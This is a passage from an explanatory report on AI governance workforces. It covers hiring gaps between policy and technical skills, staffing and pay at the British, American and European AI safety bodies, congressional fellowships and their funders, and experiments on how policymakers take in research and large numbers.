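Seniority is a weaker explanation. If the shortage were mainly of experienced political operators, technical people might be scarce in junior posts and policy people in senior ones. BlueDot's profile of a policy lead fits that pattern, but the 80,000 Hours survey doesn't, because the experience that was hard to find took only one to three years to get. Many people in Washington have that much. In Goldschmidt's sample of senior congressional staff, 55% had worked for Congress for more than ten years.

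The candidates AI safety organisations can't find are presumably people with a few years in policy who also understand AI, care about its risks and have heard of the job. Suppose a safety organisation gets 100 applicants, of whom 60 have ML literacy and ten have worked in government. If the two are unrelated, about six applicants have both. If a government office gets 100 applicants with those numbers reversed, about six again have both. The first employer will complain about the lack of policy experience and the second about the lack of technical skill, though both want the same kind of person. The overlap may be smaller in practice, since people who enjoy programming seem less likely than others to have gone into government.

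Teichman says in a comment on his report that there is demand for people who can take a broad idea and get a government to carry it out. He says they need technical knowledge, judgement about organisations and the ability to explain things to non-technical colleagues. In 2023, employers in AI governance were already looking for people who could judge whether a policy was worth having and work out what a particular official would have to do to implement it.

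A shortage of people who combine both skills seems to be the best explanation, although nobody has measured it. Governance organisations publish very little about their hiring, and none of these sources gives the number of applicants with each skill. If the explanation is right, the most useful thing to learn depends on what someone already knows. A programmer with a year to spare should probably spend it in a congressional office, while a congressional aide would gain more from learning to read a model evaluation.

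An employer can also combine the skills in a team. Maven's officials told GAO that they had brought together computer scientists, software engineers, testers, security experts and product managers, and the White House now tells agencies in its guidance to form mixed teams when they buy AI. A think tank with 15 staff can't divide the work as easily, and a legislator may have one aide for AI and several other subjects. Someone with both skills is probably most valuable to small employers like these.

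A government office that says it can't find engineers may mean that it can't find any at the salary it offers. 80,000 Hours warns that governments and think tanks pay technical staff much less than the leading AI companies do, and that the gap widens with seniority. Training more engineers would help only if some of them were willing to accept the lower salary. The British institute's large allowances for technical staff address the problem more directly.

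### Hundreds of applicants and an empty post

Employers complain about shortages even though many people apply for some jobs. *New talent is coming to AI safety*, a 2026 article, draws on 25 interviews, 18 with experienced professionals trying to enter the field and seven with leaders of organisations or people who match candidates to jobs. One organisation received 670 applications for a single post managing special projects, yet posts in the field often stay open for months.

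The applicants' explanation is that employers don't recognise experience from elsewhere. Five interviewees on the hiring side described questions about values that tested whether applicants knew the AI safety community, such as which events they had attended. Three organisations admitted that they found it hard to judge qualifications from outside the field. One applicant went through eight hiring stages over eight months for a job managing a small team. A commenter on the article with more than 20 years in applied public health, mostly in government, writes that several people had told her that former government employees were too rigid and rule-bound for AI work.

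If that attitude is common, some employers are turning away people with the experience they say they can't find, but the article is weak evidence that it is common. Most of the 18 professionals came forward after reading an earlier article on how hard it is to get into the field, so people who had found a job easily were unlikely to be included. Many of the examples also concern operations and management jobs, where technical knowledge matters less.

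Employers explain that impressive applicants can turn out to be bad at the work. One organisation found that candidates with strong operations CVs were "surprisingly underperformant" in work trials, while someone with a less obvious background did very well by setting priorities and showing independent judgement.

This is almost the only evidence in these sources on how candidates performed rather than what employers wanted, and it concerns one organisation and a different kind of job. Nobody has followed people hired for technical governance roles to see whether those from engineering did better than those from government. Without that comparison, a hiring manager who says policy experience is essential may be right, or may be generalising from the last person who did the job well.

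There is also less independent evidence than the number of interviews suggests. The 80,000 Hours survey, the MATS interviews and BlueDot's conversations add up to more than 70 responses, but the same few dozen organisations could account for many of them. The three groups that collected the responses are also closely connected. The leaders surveyed by 80,000 Hours recommended BlueDot's courses first and the MATS programme third. Coefficient Giving is the main funder of 80,000 Hours and also donates to MATS. All three groups exist to bring people into the field, so they have reasons to describe it as short of people and manageable to enter. They may still be right, and they know the employers better than anyone else does. But if the whole community is mistaken about what governments need, asking more of its members won't reveal the mistake.

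### What employers expect from automation

Advice about which skills are scarce goes out of date quickly when AI systems are learning one of them. The people Teichman interviewed for MATS Research expected organisations to need fewer junior people to carry out technical work within two to five years. They thought demand would rise for people who can choose good research questions, make strategic judgements, deal with others and direct AI systems.

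Teams at leading AI companies said their way of working had completely changed in three years and they were moving towards agents that build whole software features alone. Senior engineers got much more out of these tools than junior engineers did, because they noticed badly designed code and told the agent how to fix it. Junior engineers often accepted what the agent produced, and someone had to rewrite it later.

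The interviewees were mainly talking about research and engineering, but the same tasks exist in governance. A junior analyst might run a standard benchmark on a new model, tidy a dataset of chip shipments or turn a spreadsheet into charts. AI agents can already do much of this. The interviewees expected judgement to matter more. In governance, that would include deciding whether a benchmark tests what a minister is worried about.

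Interviewees also saw growing demand, especially in governance, for people who manage projects across organisations and turn technical work into action. This favours people with policy experience, though perhaps less than it seems, because drafting explanations for policymakers is being automated along with coding. Language models can write a clear two-page memo, but they are less able to replace an adviser whom a senator's aide has known for years and will call the evening before a vote. If the interviewees are right about the value of dealing with people, building such relationships will probably be a bigger advantage than writing well for non-experts.

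The technical organisations told Teichman that they had too few senior people to supervise juniors, so they mostly hired people who could work without supervision. If they also give junior tasks to AI systems, fewer people will get the experience they need to become senior. Government placements might help, because agencies and legislators' offices still train beginners, but beginners there would learn about institutions, not how to test a model.

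These are predictions. MATS published a similar report in May 2024, and Teichman told a reader that they hadn't formally assessed how well it had held up. His impression was that the main types of role it described still made sense, but that employers cared less than before about people who mainly run experiments quickly. The timing is especially uncertain. METR's time horizons have grown so fast since the interviews that an employer who expected the change to take five years may already have revised that estimate.

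## Who holds the technical posts in legislatures and agencies

In October 2026, apparently no member of the US House of Representatives directly employed anyone who worked only on AI. Irwin reported this in the newsletter Transformer, along with Representative Moran's plan to hire the first such person for the Congress that begins in January 2027. The finding excludes committee staff and fellows paid by outside organisations, who together have most of the technical knowledge in Congress.

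### From a committee briefing to a vote

Committee staff prepare briefings for their committee's members. Each member's personal staff then interpret the briefing and fit it to the member's priorities. Moran told Irwin that every other office has someone who handles AI when it comes up, but that AI is only one of that person's subjects.

These briefings are written for readers with little background knowledge. The House Science Committee (2026), for example, defined a "full-time equivalent" position in its paper for a July 2026 hearing on the White House science office's budget. A reader who needs that definition will also need definitions of "time horizon" and "compute threshold."

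Information can get lost at each step. Suppose a committee is considering a bill on models that help with cyberattacks, and an evaluator reports that a model failed all 50 attempts at a hacking task. The evaluator knows that the true success rate could still be about 6%. The committee's briefing correctly says that the model "did not complete the task in testing". A member's personal aide, who also covers tax and farming, reads this the night before the vote and tells the member that the model can't hack. Nobody lied, and each version was only slightly shorter than the last, but the member now believes something the evaluator would not have said.

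So the evaluator has to explain the result to committee staff, who explain it to personal staff, who explain it to the member. The first explanation requires statistics, while the last requires knowing what the member cares about and has to decide. An aide who understands the 6% figure can still fail by spending their only five minutes with the member on the confidence interval. ML literacy is useful at every step because someone has to recognise which details can't be dropped.

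Members who don't sit on a committee that handles technology bills get less help from committee staff. Moran sits on the tax and ethics committees and on a committee on China, which has technology staff but can't amend bills or send them to the full House. His new fellow will therefore do some of the work that committee staff do for other members, though the post doesn't require a background in AI.

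Committee expertise also depends on elections, since the party in power hires most of the committee staff. Congress used to have a more permanent source of expertise, the Office of Technology Assessment, which wrote technical studies for committees from the 1970s until Congress stopped funding it in 1995. The Government Accountability Office and the Congressional Research Service now do some of that work, but neither focuses mainly on AI.

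### The British, American and European bodies

When government agencies employ experts, legislators can also learn from them. Britain's AI Security Institute, the US Commerce Department's AI testing centre and the European AI Office do similar work with very different resources.

| | AI Security Institute | American testing centre | European AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | More than 100 technical, plus policy and operations | Money for perhaps 50 to 70 people | 36 enforcing the rules on general-purpose models in August 2026; about 40 more posts advertised |
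| Access to models | Voluntary agreements | Mostly voluntary agreements | Can demand it by law |
| Work done in-house | Testing, safety research, advice to ministers | Testing, guidelines, tools | Requests to companies, evaluations, legal cases |
| Help from outside | Research grants, secondments | Guest researchers | Contractors, scientific panel |

The British institute has the largest technical staff but no legal power over companies. DSIT, the science department it belongs to, reports that the institute has tested more than 30 of the most advanced models and has access agreements with the major developers. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that those agreements depend on goodwill. In September 2026, the White House asked American companies to withhold new models from the institute until US agencies had reviewed them, and the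 institute lost its early access for 17 days, which more engineers would not have prevented.

The AI Security Institute says its budget is £66 million a year. In October, the government announced another £120 million, almost two years' worth of the existing budget (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026).

The American centre gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of what the British institute gets, according to ABC News. Other sources give somewhat different figures. NIST (2026) puts the budget at $11 million and planned to raise it to $28 million in the 2027 fiscal year, while the think tank IFP gives an operating budget of $15 million. A rough calculation shows how many people this could employ. The middle of the salary range that NIST advertised for a research scientist is about $160,000. If benefits and overheads add a third, each person costs about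 $213,000:

$10,000,000 ÷ $213,000 ≈ 47 people

With $15 million, the number is about 70. Both figures leave out any money the centre spends on computing, so the real number is probably lower.

Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Congress in January that the centre could benefit from more resources (FedScoop, 2026). Representative Jay Obernolte, a member of the governing party who has a master's degree in AI, thinks it needs close to $100 million a year (FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*).

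The European office has the strongest powers but a small team to use them, so it relies partly on outsiders. The AI Act gives it a scientific panel of up to 60 experts, who must be independent of AI developers. They advise the office and can formally alert it to a model they think poses a systemic risk. The panel could have more members than the enforcement team had in August, but they work part-time and can't run a case. In 2025, the Commission also offered contracts worth about €9 million for building and running evaluations of risks such as cyberattacks and loss of control.

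### Who leads them, and who they answer to

The American centre has struggled to keep a director. In April 2026, a new director lost the job within days. The replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, without public explanation, according to *Trump's head of AI safety agency just resigned* (Collins, 2026). In November, the head of NIST was still running the centre as acting director.

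In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House and report to Kratsios and to Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. An unnamed White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. A month later, two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked the centre's officials to report to it informally. Both accounts rely on anonymous sources, but both describe the White House seeking to have the centre's officials report to it.

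Critics worry that officials close to the president might alter or suppress unwelcome findings. Others think the move could bring the centre more attention and money. Both could happen, because an evaluator close to the decision-makers has more chances to explain a result to them but also more reason to soften it.

In June, the Office of Senator Budd (2026) sent a letter about reports that somebody had ordered the centre to stop publishing its test results. The senator addressed it to Cairncross and Kratsios rather than the Commerce Secretary, so he apparently already thought the White House was in charge. When the centre doesn't publish its results, congressional aides have to rely on the companies' own system cards or on reports from Britain.

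Like the American centre's, the British institute's leadership has changed a lot, though the government has filled the director's post. By September, Henry de Zoete had become permanent director, replacing an interim director from the intelligence agency GCHQ. That month, Jade Leung, the chief technology officer, became vice-chair and an adviser to the government's AI taskforce (Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026)). Geoffrey Irving, the chief scientist, has left for family reasons.

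### Pay and the speed of hiring

Low pay is the usual explanation for why governments can't get technical staff. Federal salaries top out at around $250,000, a fraction of what even an average AI specialist can earn in industry, according to the America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*.

But the British institute pays less than that. Most of its offers are between £65,000 and £145,000 (less than $200,000), according to a copy of one of its advertisements on Jobs Radar. AI companies also pay less in London than in San Francisco, so the gap between government and company pay may be smaller there. Even so, the American centre's difficulties seem to come more from its small budget and unsettled leadership than from the federal pay limit.

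Hiring speed also matters. When the British institute began hiring, its candidates were used to going from application to first day in about a week. The Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) describes how the commission helped the institute hire faster. British civil service jobs normally require open competition, but the commission gave the institute "class approvals", which let it hire a small number of people for certain kinds of role without open competition, as long as it held both technical and behavioural interviews. The commission monitored the results, raised the number of people the institute could hire this way, and has since extended the approach to other organisations.

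One drawback is that the exceptions are for fixed periods, so some of the expertise is temporary. Hiring without open competition also makes it easier to pick people the recruiters already know. The commission publishes the more senior exceptions it approves, so outsiders can check at least those.

At a conference in November 2026, Jennifer Anastasoff of the Tech Talent Project, which recruits technologists for American governments, suggested a much less demanding test, which is whether an agency could hire an interested candidate within two months. MeriTalk's *Experts Urge Faster Hiring and Stronger Support for Government Tech Talent* reports that about 11,000 technologists have told her organisation they are interested in government work. Expressing interest takes little effort, and few of the 11,000 may know much about AI models. But if one in a hundred does, that is still 110 people,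 more than the American centre could pay.

### Fellowships

Fellowships avoid much of the hiring problem because an outside organisation chooses the fellow and often pays the salary. The programmes look for different kinds of candidates.

The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) runs the oldest large fellowship program, which has placed scientists in Congress since 1973 and later added federal agencies. Applicants need a doctorate, or a master's degree in engineering and at least three years of work experience. TechCongress, which placed its first fellows in 2016, seeks software engineers, data scientists, security specialists and similar candidates, and doesn't require a doctorate. The Horizon Institute for Public Service began in 2022 and concentrates on AI, biotechnology and other emerging technologies. It places fellows in agencies, congressional offices and think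 tanks for up to two years.

These programmes take people who already have expertise in a subject and mainly teach them how a bill moves, what a committee does and how to write a short memo, rather than machine learning. Hiring managers say technical applicants lack these skills. The training is brief, and fellows do most of their learning in the office. Alexandra Reeve Givens, who runs the Center for Democracy & Technology, told the same conference that early orientation helps because a fellow's time is limited.

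Competition for places can be fierce. NobleReach, a newer programme for young technologists in general, had 250 applicants for 20 places in its first year and 3,000 applicants two cohorts later.

AAAS has estimated that 40% to 50% of its fellows go on working in policy afterwards, including in jobs outside government. The estimate doesn't show how many would have gone into policy anyway, which is likely to be a lot, since they all applied for a policy fellowship. A better evaluation would compare fellows with finalists who narrowly missed a place, counting how many in each group were working in government five years later. It would also ask host offices whether the fellow's advice changed anything, though their answers may be favourable because they received a year of free labour.

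### Who pays for the fellows

In October 2023, Politico reported that Horizon was paying fellows who worked on AI in congressional offices and federal agencies, mainly with money from Open Philanthropy, the foundation now called Coefficient Giving. Critics argued that a single donor concerned about catastrophic risks was shaping AI rules through staff who looked neutral, and that Congress would give less attention to harms AI was already causing.

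Horizon answered that it has no policy agenda and doesn't screen applicants for their beliefs about AI risk. The offices also choose and supervise their fellows, so a member who dislikes a fellow's advice can ignore it.

This is a good answer to the charge that a donor instructs fellows, but a weaker one to the charge that the donor influences who gets the posts. A programme that advertises among people who worry about AI risk will get applicants who share that worry, even if nobody asks them about it. And a member can overrule advice only after noticing that it is one-sided, which is hard when the fellow is the only person in the office who understands the subject.

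Donors with the opposite interests raise the same problem. In December 2023, Politico reported that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia were helping to pay for AAAS fellows who worked on AI in the Senate. AAAS said that the companies had no part in choosing the fellows. An office that turned down every fellow with outside funding would still be subject to outside influence, since it would probably get more of its technical explanations from company lobbyists.

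The most direct solution is for Congress to pay the fellows itself. Moran is recruiting his own fellow as a member of his personal staff. Few other offices have done this so far, and a member who hires an AI specialist has less money for the staff who answer constituents. Until more offices do, publishing who funds each fellow and keeping fellows from working on bills that directly affect their funders would deal with the worst conflicts of interest.

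Agencies also bring in outside experts temporarily. NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* invites experts to join as guest researchers or employees. According to congress.wiki's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), a Senate bill would add research-security rules for temporary fellows from outside the government and extend NIST's special hiring authority for technical experts until 2035.

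### Employing experts or contracting the work out

A government could also buy technical work from companies, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri want Britain to do more of this. In their plan, the AI Security Institute would help set the standard for firms that test AI systems, the national accreditation body would certify the firms that meet it, and public bodies would buy tests from those firms. The institute could then keep its own technical staff, whom Cavanaugh and Camilleri call its "most critical asset", for work that nobody else can do.

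Contracting suits work that is specialised or occasional. An agency that needs a virologist for six weeks shouldn't create a permanent post. A contracting firm can also put 20 people on a job quickly and take them off again.

Relying on an outside firm works less well when the firm has other customers. A company that tests models for a government may hope to sell the same service to the models' developers, and a certificate of competence doesn't remove that conflict of interest. Some of the work also involves classified information or company secrets, which governments and companies may prefer to share only with officials.

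Evidence on how the two approaches compare is thin. One study, published in *Health Affairs* in November 2025, looked at Medicaid, the American public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Federal officials and the government's own technologists helped four states with their renewal systems. Automated renewals rose by 21.6 percentage points relative to other states, and refusals for procedural reasons, such as missing paperwork, fell by 8.3 points. But the study compared states with and without this help, so contractors might have done as well. Fixing a renewal system also has a clearer goal than advising on an AI bill.

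Agencies can lose their in-house teams quickly. A research group at the IRS, the US tax agency, lost 63 employees in 2025 who had spent at least part of their time on AI. The agency had 126 active uses of AI at the time and no plan to replace the lost skills.

The strongest argument for having some experts on staff is that a government needs them even when it buys from others. The Veterans Affairs team that struggled to compare software bids had contractors to choose from, but nobody who could tell which was best. Similarly, an official who can't interpret an evaluation score has to accept the contractor's conclusions. A small office could reasonably contract out most of its testing, but it would be risky not to keep one or two people with working ML skill on staff to write the specification, read the raw results and ask for a rerun.

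### Experts whom nobody consults

A legislature or agency can employ excellent technical staff and still make decisions without them, and a staff list would not show this. Within three months, Britain had examples of both good and bad staff access to decision-makers.

On 29 November 2026, the AI Security Institute (2026) sent the prime minister, Andy Burnham, a four-page letter warning that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that no reliable proof shows they will work for more powerful systems. The next day, the government published the letter and Burnham told a parliamentary committee that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). The experts reached the decision-maker in one step, rather than the three in the example from Congress.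 The timing doesn't prove that the letter changed his mind, since he may have asked for it to support something he already planned to say.

Legislators had more trouble getting the institute's help. In July, the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee (2026) asked to meet the institute for an inquiry into AI and work. It waited almost two months for a reply, and the institute then proposed a date when members would be away. The institute is part of the executive, so it has good reasons to put ministers first, but its 100 technical staff gave the committee little help over the summer.

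Residence requirements for security clearance can also prevent experts from sharing what they know in classified settings, says Wallich, an interviewee in GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government*. Researchers from abroad can join the AI Security Institute, but the institute says that ordinary clearance usually requires at least two years of recent residence in Britain, and the highest level usually requires ten. A cleared colleague may therefore have to explain a newly arrived researcher's test results in a secret meeting.

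Irving describes the opposite experience in *Reflections on AISI*. He had frequent access to very senior officials and saw "many examples" of technical research informing important policy choices. His access was probably better than most. He also says much of this happens behind the scenes, so outsiders cannot check how often the advice changed a decision.

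## Experiments on explaining research to policymakers

Irving saw research inform policy, but nobody can know what the officials would have decided without it. Experimenters can estimate the effect of an explanation by randomly choosing which policymakers receive it and comparing them with the rest. Most trials of this kind concern health or schools. Apparently only one large trial has dealt with AI policy, and it measured legislators' interest, which is easier to observe than their understanding.

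### Emails about AI to 7,300 offices

Schiff and Schiff (2023), in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting*, report an experiment in which they and an AI think tank emailed more than 7,300 US state legislative offices in late 2021. Some offices got a story, such as that of Robert Williams, who was mistakenly arrested because of facial recognition. Others got neutral facts about AI with a fact sheet. A control group got only background on the think tank and a link to its website. Each of the three kinds of email came in two versions, one about economic and technological competition and one about ethics.

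Engagement meant that someone in the office clicked on the story or fact sheet, or registered for or attended a webinar in December 2021. Compared with the control message, expert information raised engagement by 28% and stories raised it by 34%.

The trial can't show whether expert information or stories work better. If 10% of offices responded to the control message and each kind of email went to a third of the offices, 12.8% would have responded to expert information and 13.4% to stories. The 95% interval for the difference would run from about minus 1.3 to plus 2.5 percentage points. For a difference of this size, the interval would exclude zero only with about 24,000 offices in each group, and the United States has only about 7,400 state legislators.

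Legislatures with more staff and longer sessions engaged more, and so did states with less experience of AI policy. The ethical version drew as much engagement as the economic one, and Schiff and Schiff write that this held regardless of party. The result for inexperienced states may matter less now because few offices are new to the subject. Legislators in 48 states introduced 1,346 bills on AI in 2026, according to Transformer's *How to fill Congress’s AI knowledge gap*.

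Clicking on a link also doesn't mean that a policymaker will act. In a small pilot in *Nudging policymakers on gendered impacts of policy*, researchers emailed 20 policymakers a link to a public pledge. About 35% clicked on the link, and none signed the pledge. Newer field experiments still tend to study attention. *Which information do politicians pay attention to* tracked whether election candidates clicked on a link to a report, and Pereira, Perez and colleagues (2026) varied the invitation to a climate webinar for local politicians in six countries.

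### Matching researchers with congressional offices

A more ambitious trial, reported by Crowley, Scott and colleagues in *Lawmakers Use of Scientific Evidence Can Be Improved*, looked at what legislators wrote into bills. The team randomly assigned 96 congressional offices either to a programme that matched them with researchers on child and family policy or to a control group that received publicly available research materials. A policy associate first asked each office in the programme what it was working on and what it needed to know. The team then found researchers in that area, trained them to work with Congress, and arranged meetings. Some offices later asked for a fact sheet, a briefing or comments on a draft bill.

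Over the next six months, the 96 offices introduced 405 bills on children and families, and 108 of them contained language about research. According to the paper, "23.30% more" of the supported offices than of the control offices introduced a bill with such language. The two groups had not differed in the six months before the trial.

The 23% figure could be a relative increase or a gap in percentage points. The paper's other percentages imply that the analysis covered 92 offices, 60 of which introduced at least one bill with research language. If the groups were the same size, a relative increase of 23% would mean about 33 offices against 27, while a gap of 23 percentage points would mean about 35 against 25. The result therefore depends on a difference of about six to ten offices. Social Science Space's *Connecting legislators and researchers leads to policies based on scientific evidence*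 (2024), a summary for general readers by a member of the team, reports the figure as 23% more bills, although the paper's figure is for offices that introduced at least one.

Staff in the supported offices also rated research 7% more highly as a way to understand issues. They didn't value it more for deciding on a specific policy or defending a position they already held. This may be the most realistic outcome for an adviser on AI. Explaining distillation to an aide might not change an upcoming vote, but it could affect how the aide interprets later bills.

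The trial also randomised 226 researchers. Those in the programme learned more about lobbying rules and came to see more value in working with policymakers, while those who got a standard training curriculum declined on both measures. Technical people can apparently learn some of what hiring managers say they lack if someone arranges contact with policymakers for them.

*To Support Evidence-Based Policymaking, Bring Researchers and Policymakers Together* (Crowley and Scott, 2023) reports similar results for other subjects, including substance abuse and human trafficking, and for state legislation. However, the people who designed the programme also evaluated it. Counting research language also can't show whether a bill used the research correctly, and the count includes bills that merely call for a study.

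### Cheaper versions by email

Arranging meetings takes a lot of staff time, so the same group tried email. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Scott, Collier and colleagues (2023), in *SciComm Optimizer for Policy Engagement*, sent up to 75 short emails with fact sheets to about 3,000 state legislators on health committees and nothing to about 1,000 others. Legislators who received the emails wrote 24% more social media posts about COVID-19 that contained research language (95% interval 4% to 48%).

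This came to an estimated 789 extra posts in 16 months, or about one for every four legislators. The researchers didn't check whether the posts were accurate. Their abstract also contains an error that people who explain research should learn to catch. They wrote that legislators who got the emails wrote 31% fewer posts about creating new knowledge, but the rate ratio in the table is 0.31, which means 31% as many posts, or 69% fewer.

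In five later trials on substance use, the group tested whether stories help. *Emails with personal stories may be more likely to catch lawmakers' attention* (Brennen, 2025) reports that legislators clicked on a fact sheet more often when the sender described their own experience or their reasons for studying the subject. Someone else's story didn't help and sometimes reduced clicks. In the AI trial, however, stories about other people or countries worked. The effect of a story may depend on the subject, the sender or what the control group received, so telling a story is not yet a reliable rule. *Partisan differences in the effects of economic evidence and local data* (Purtle, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) found that the effect of material on behavioural health can also depend on the recipient's party.

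### Explaining where a number came from

*Evidence-Based Decisions and Education Policymakers* (Nakajima, 2021) is the closest test of explanation. Nakajima asked 2,079 American education officials to predict how much charter schools, which are publicly funded but independently run, raised maths scores in one city. The average guess was 0.03 standard deviations, a unit that compares a gain with the usual spread of scores. Nakajima then told some officials that researchers put the effect at 0.25. Others got the same figure with a short, plain explanation of how researchers had calculated it by comparing pupils who won and lost admission lotteries.

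Right afterwards, the explanation seemed to make no difference. Officials in both groups moved about 35% of the way from their own guess to the researchers' figure. Six weeks later, those who had seen only the figure were 7% of the way there, while those who had also read the explanation were 20% of the way. An official who started at 0.03 would have ended at about 0.05 without the explanation and 0.07 with it.

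The advantage of explaining the method appeared only later, so a briefer who judges an explanation by the immediate reaction could easily choose the wrong one. The advantage didn't vary detectably with the officials' scores on a test of scientific reasoning. For AI, this suggests briefly telling an aide that METR gets a time horizon by timing people on the same tasks it gives the models, instead of giving only the 27-hour figure.

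The explanation didn't change what officials recommended. But Nakajima had asked them to rank several issues by urgency for their own agency, and someone can learn that charter schools work well and still think another problem is more pressing. A question about whether to open a charter school would have been a better test.

Other experiments suggest that officials pay little attention to method unless somebody explains it. *What policymakers want* (Spohn, Lasky-Fink and Linos, 2026) reports a November 2025 experiment in which 1,713 US local government employees saw pairs of imaginary programmes with randomly varied features and were asked which they would recommend. A large effect made a recommendation 28 percentage points more likely than no effect. Using a randomised experiment instead of a focus group added only 2.2 points, which could have been chance, and raising the sample from 20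 people to 5,000 added 3.2. Political support mattered more, with a difference of 8.9 points between favourable and unfavourable conditions.

Officials also believed that studies with large effects were better studies, although only the effect size had changed. They could overrate an AI evaluation with a dramatic result in the same way. Nakajima's officials did prefer larger studies, perhaps because they chose without seeing the results, so a large effect could not distract them.

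Spohn and colleagues found that large effects were over 10 points more likely to lead to a recommendation when presented as a percentage change instead of a change in percentage points. Suppose an old model solves 5 of 50 hacking tasks and a new one solves 8. An adviser can truthfully call this a 60% improvement or a rise of six percentage points, and the first will probably cause more alarm. With only 50 tasks, the difference could also be due to chance. Giving the raw counts seems fairest, though the experiment didn't test that format.

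Only 0.7% of the people invited took part, and only 2.5% of participants were elected officials, so the results may not apply to senators. However, the participants work in government, unlike those in most research on how people understand numbers.

### How to present 10^25 and 10^26

The European and Californian compute thresholds differ by a factor of ten, but their exponents, 25 and 26, look almost the same. People misjudge even the large numbers they see in the news. Landy (2013), in *Estimating Large Numbers*, asked American adults to place numbers on a line. About half did it correctly, but nearly all the others put a million about halfway between a thousand and a billion, when it belongs a thousandth of the way along. They seemed to treat "thousand, million, billion" as evenly spaced steps, and an aide could easily make the same mistake with exponents.

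Expressing large sums as amounts per person helps people compare them. Boyce-Jacino, Peters and colleagues (2022), in *Large numbers cause magnitude neglect*, asked people to rate how well a COVID-19 relief package would work. On a 100-point scale, people who read about payments to individuals rated $24,000 about 36 points higher than $1,200, while those who read about the national total rated $2 trillion only about 10 points higher than $100 billion, although the larger amount was 20 times the smaller in both cases. In another experiment, people who saw the per-person costs of eight programmes ranked them more accurately from memory than people who saw national totals.

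Measuring costs in an unfamiliar unit, "capitol domes" worth $20 million each, also improved the rankings. This is useful for AI, where no familiar unit exists. An adviser can treat Europe's compute threshold as 1, which puts California's at 10, Llama 3.1 405B at 3.8 and Kimi K2 at 0.3. This may work better than the 100,000 chips in the explanation for a California aide, since 100,000 is itself a large number.

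These participants were members of the public, but the Office of Evaluation Sciences' *Understanding and Improving How Policymakers Respond to Program Impact* describes a related experiment with 191 US federal employees, who said how much they would pay for imaginary programmes. Their valuations had an elasticity of 0.33 with respect to a programme's impact, where 1 would mean that value rises in proportion to impact. At that elasticity, a programme with ten times the impact is valued only about twice as highly (10^0.33 ≈ 2.1).

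Two simple aids made the officials more responsive. Showing two programmes side by side raised the elasticity by 0.26, and converting the total cost into a yearly cost per person affected raised it by 0.20. *Understanding and Increasing Policymakers' Sensitivity to Program Impact* (Toma and Bell, 2022) reports a similar experiment on the public. Their elasticity without the aids was lower, at 0.21, but the aids raised it by about as much. This is some reason to expect other findings about the public to apply to officials.

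People also underestimate exponential growth. In *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, participants predicted how many cases a fast-spreading disease would cause in 30 days. The right answer was about a million. When given the growth rate, 90% guessed too low, and the median guess was 15,000. When given the doubling time instead, 67% guessed too low, and the median was 256,000. Asking how long the disease would take to reach a million cases helped even more. With that question and the doubling time, only 21% underestimated the disease's growth. *Intuition and exponential growth* found that doubling times had the same advantage when growth was slower.

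An adviser could give the doubling time Heim found for training compute, six months, and then work out when training compute would reach a threshold. California's threshold is ten times Europe's, which is about 3.3 doublings, so training compute would go from Europe's to California's in about 20 months. "It quadruples every year" is equally correct, but the listener would have to calculate the 20 months.

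Charts of AI progress often have a logarithmic scale, on which each step up the axis multiplies the value. Romano, Sotis and colleagues tested such a scale on about 2,000 Americans in 2020, using charts of COVID-19 deaths. 84% of those shown an ordinary scale answered a basic question about the curve correctly, compared with 41% of those shown a logarithmic one. A Canadian experiment that year found that the scale didn't affect people's support for lockdowns, so misreading a chart doesn't always change someone's opinion. An adviser comparing two thresholds needs only a pair of bars on an ordinary scale. A history of training compute needs a logarithmic scale, because on an ordinary one all the older models would lie flat along the bottom, but the adviser should explain that each gridline is ten times the one below.

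A policymaker may misread a clear figure because it is unwelcome. Baekgaard and colleagues (2019) gave 954 Danish politicians tables comparing, for example, a public and a private provider of a service. The politicians interpreted the tables less accurately when the figures contradicted their views, and giving them more evidence strengthened the influence of their views. An adviser whose legislator thinks compute thresholds are pointless might therefore do better with one clear comparison than with five. It may also help to go through the numbers before saying whose argument they support.

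| Difficulty | What to tell the aide | Tested on officials? |
|---|---|---|
| Exponents look alike | "If Europe's line is 1, California's is 10" | Only a similar aid, cost per person |
| A single figure is hard to judge | Both thresholds next to each other | Yes, with programmes instead of thresholds |
| Growth seems slower than it is | "At this rate, it takes 20 months to get from one to the other" | Apparently not |
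| Logarithmic charts | Two bars on an ordinary scale | Apparently not |
| Unwelcome figures | One comparison, with the numbers before the argument | The problem yes, this remedy no |

### What briefers report

People who brief legislators on AI have published accounts of what works, but these are case reports, not experiments. In May 2025, Leticia García Martínez of ControlAI described what the group had learned from briefing more than 70 British parliamentarians. She found that very few of them kept up with AI or its risks. ControlAI campaigns for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems, and more than 100 parliamentarians had publicly backed its campaign by December 2025.

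This is good evidence that busy legislators will listen to a briefing on AI and act on it, but poor evidence that they understand it, because a politician can sign a statement without being able to say what a compute threshold is. The parliamentarians who agreed to meet were also probably more interested than those who didn't. A company that opposes new rules could brief the same people, count how many came to agree with it, and report a similar success. Transformer has raised concerns about this kind of influence in Congress, where offices rely on fellows and industry briefings.

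An experimenter could offer briefings to a random half of the members to separate the effect of the briefing from the interest of those who accept it. Scott and colleagues cite a similar experiment on another subject, in which legislators who received a non-partisan technical briefing on a bill were 60% more likely to support it. Supporting a bill is a real political decision, but more support isn't necessarily a better decision, because a good briefing on a bad bill should reduce support.

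Who hears the explanation may also matter. VoxDev's *Mattie Toma* summarises work from April 2026 which found that evidence was significantly more likely to spread through an organisation when researchers gave it to senior rather than junior staff. Advisers often meet with a junior aide, so they might ask for the chief of staff to join.

### Chatbots as explainers

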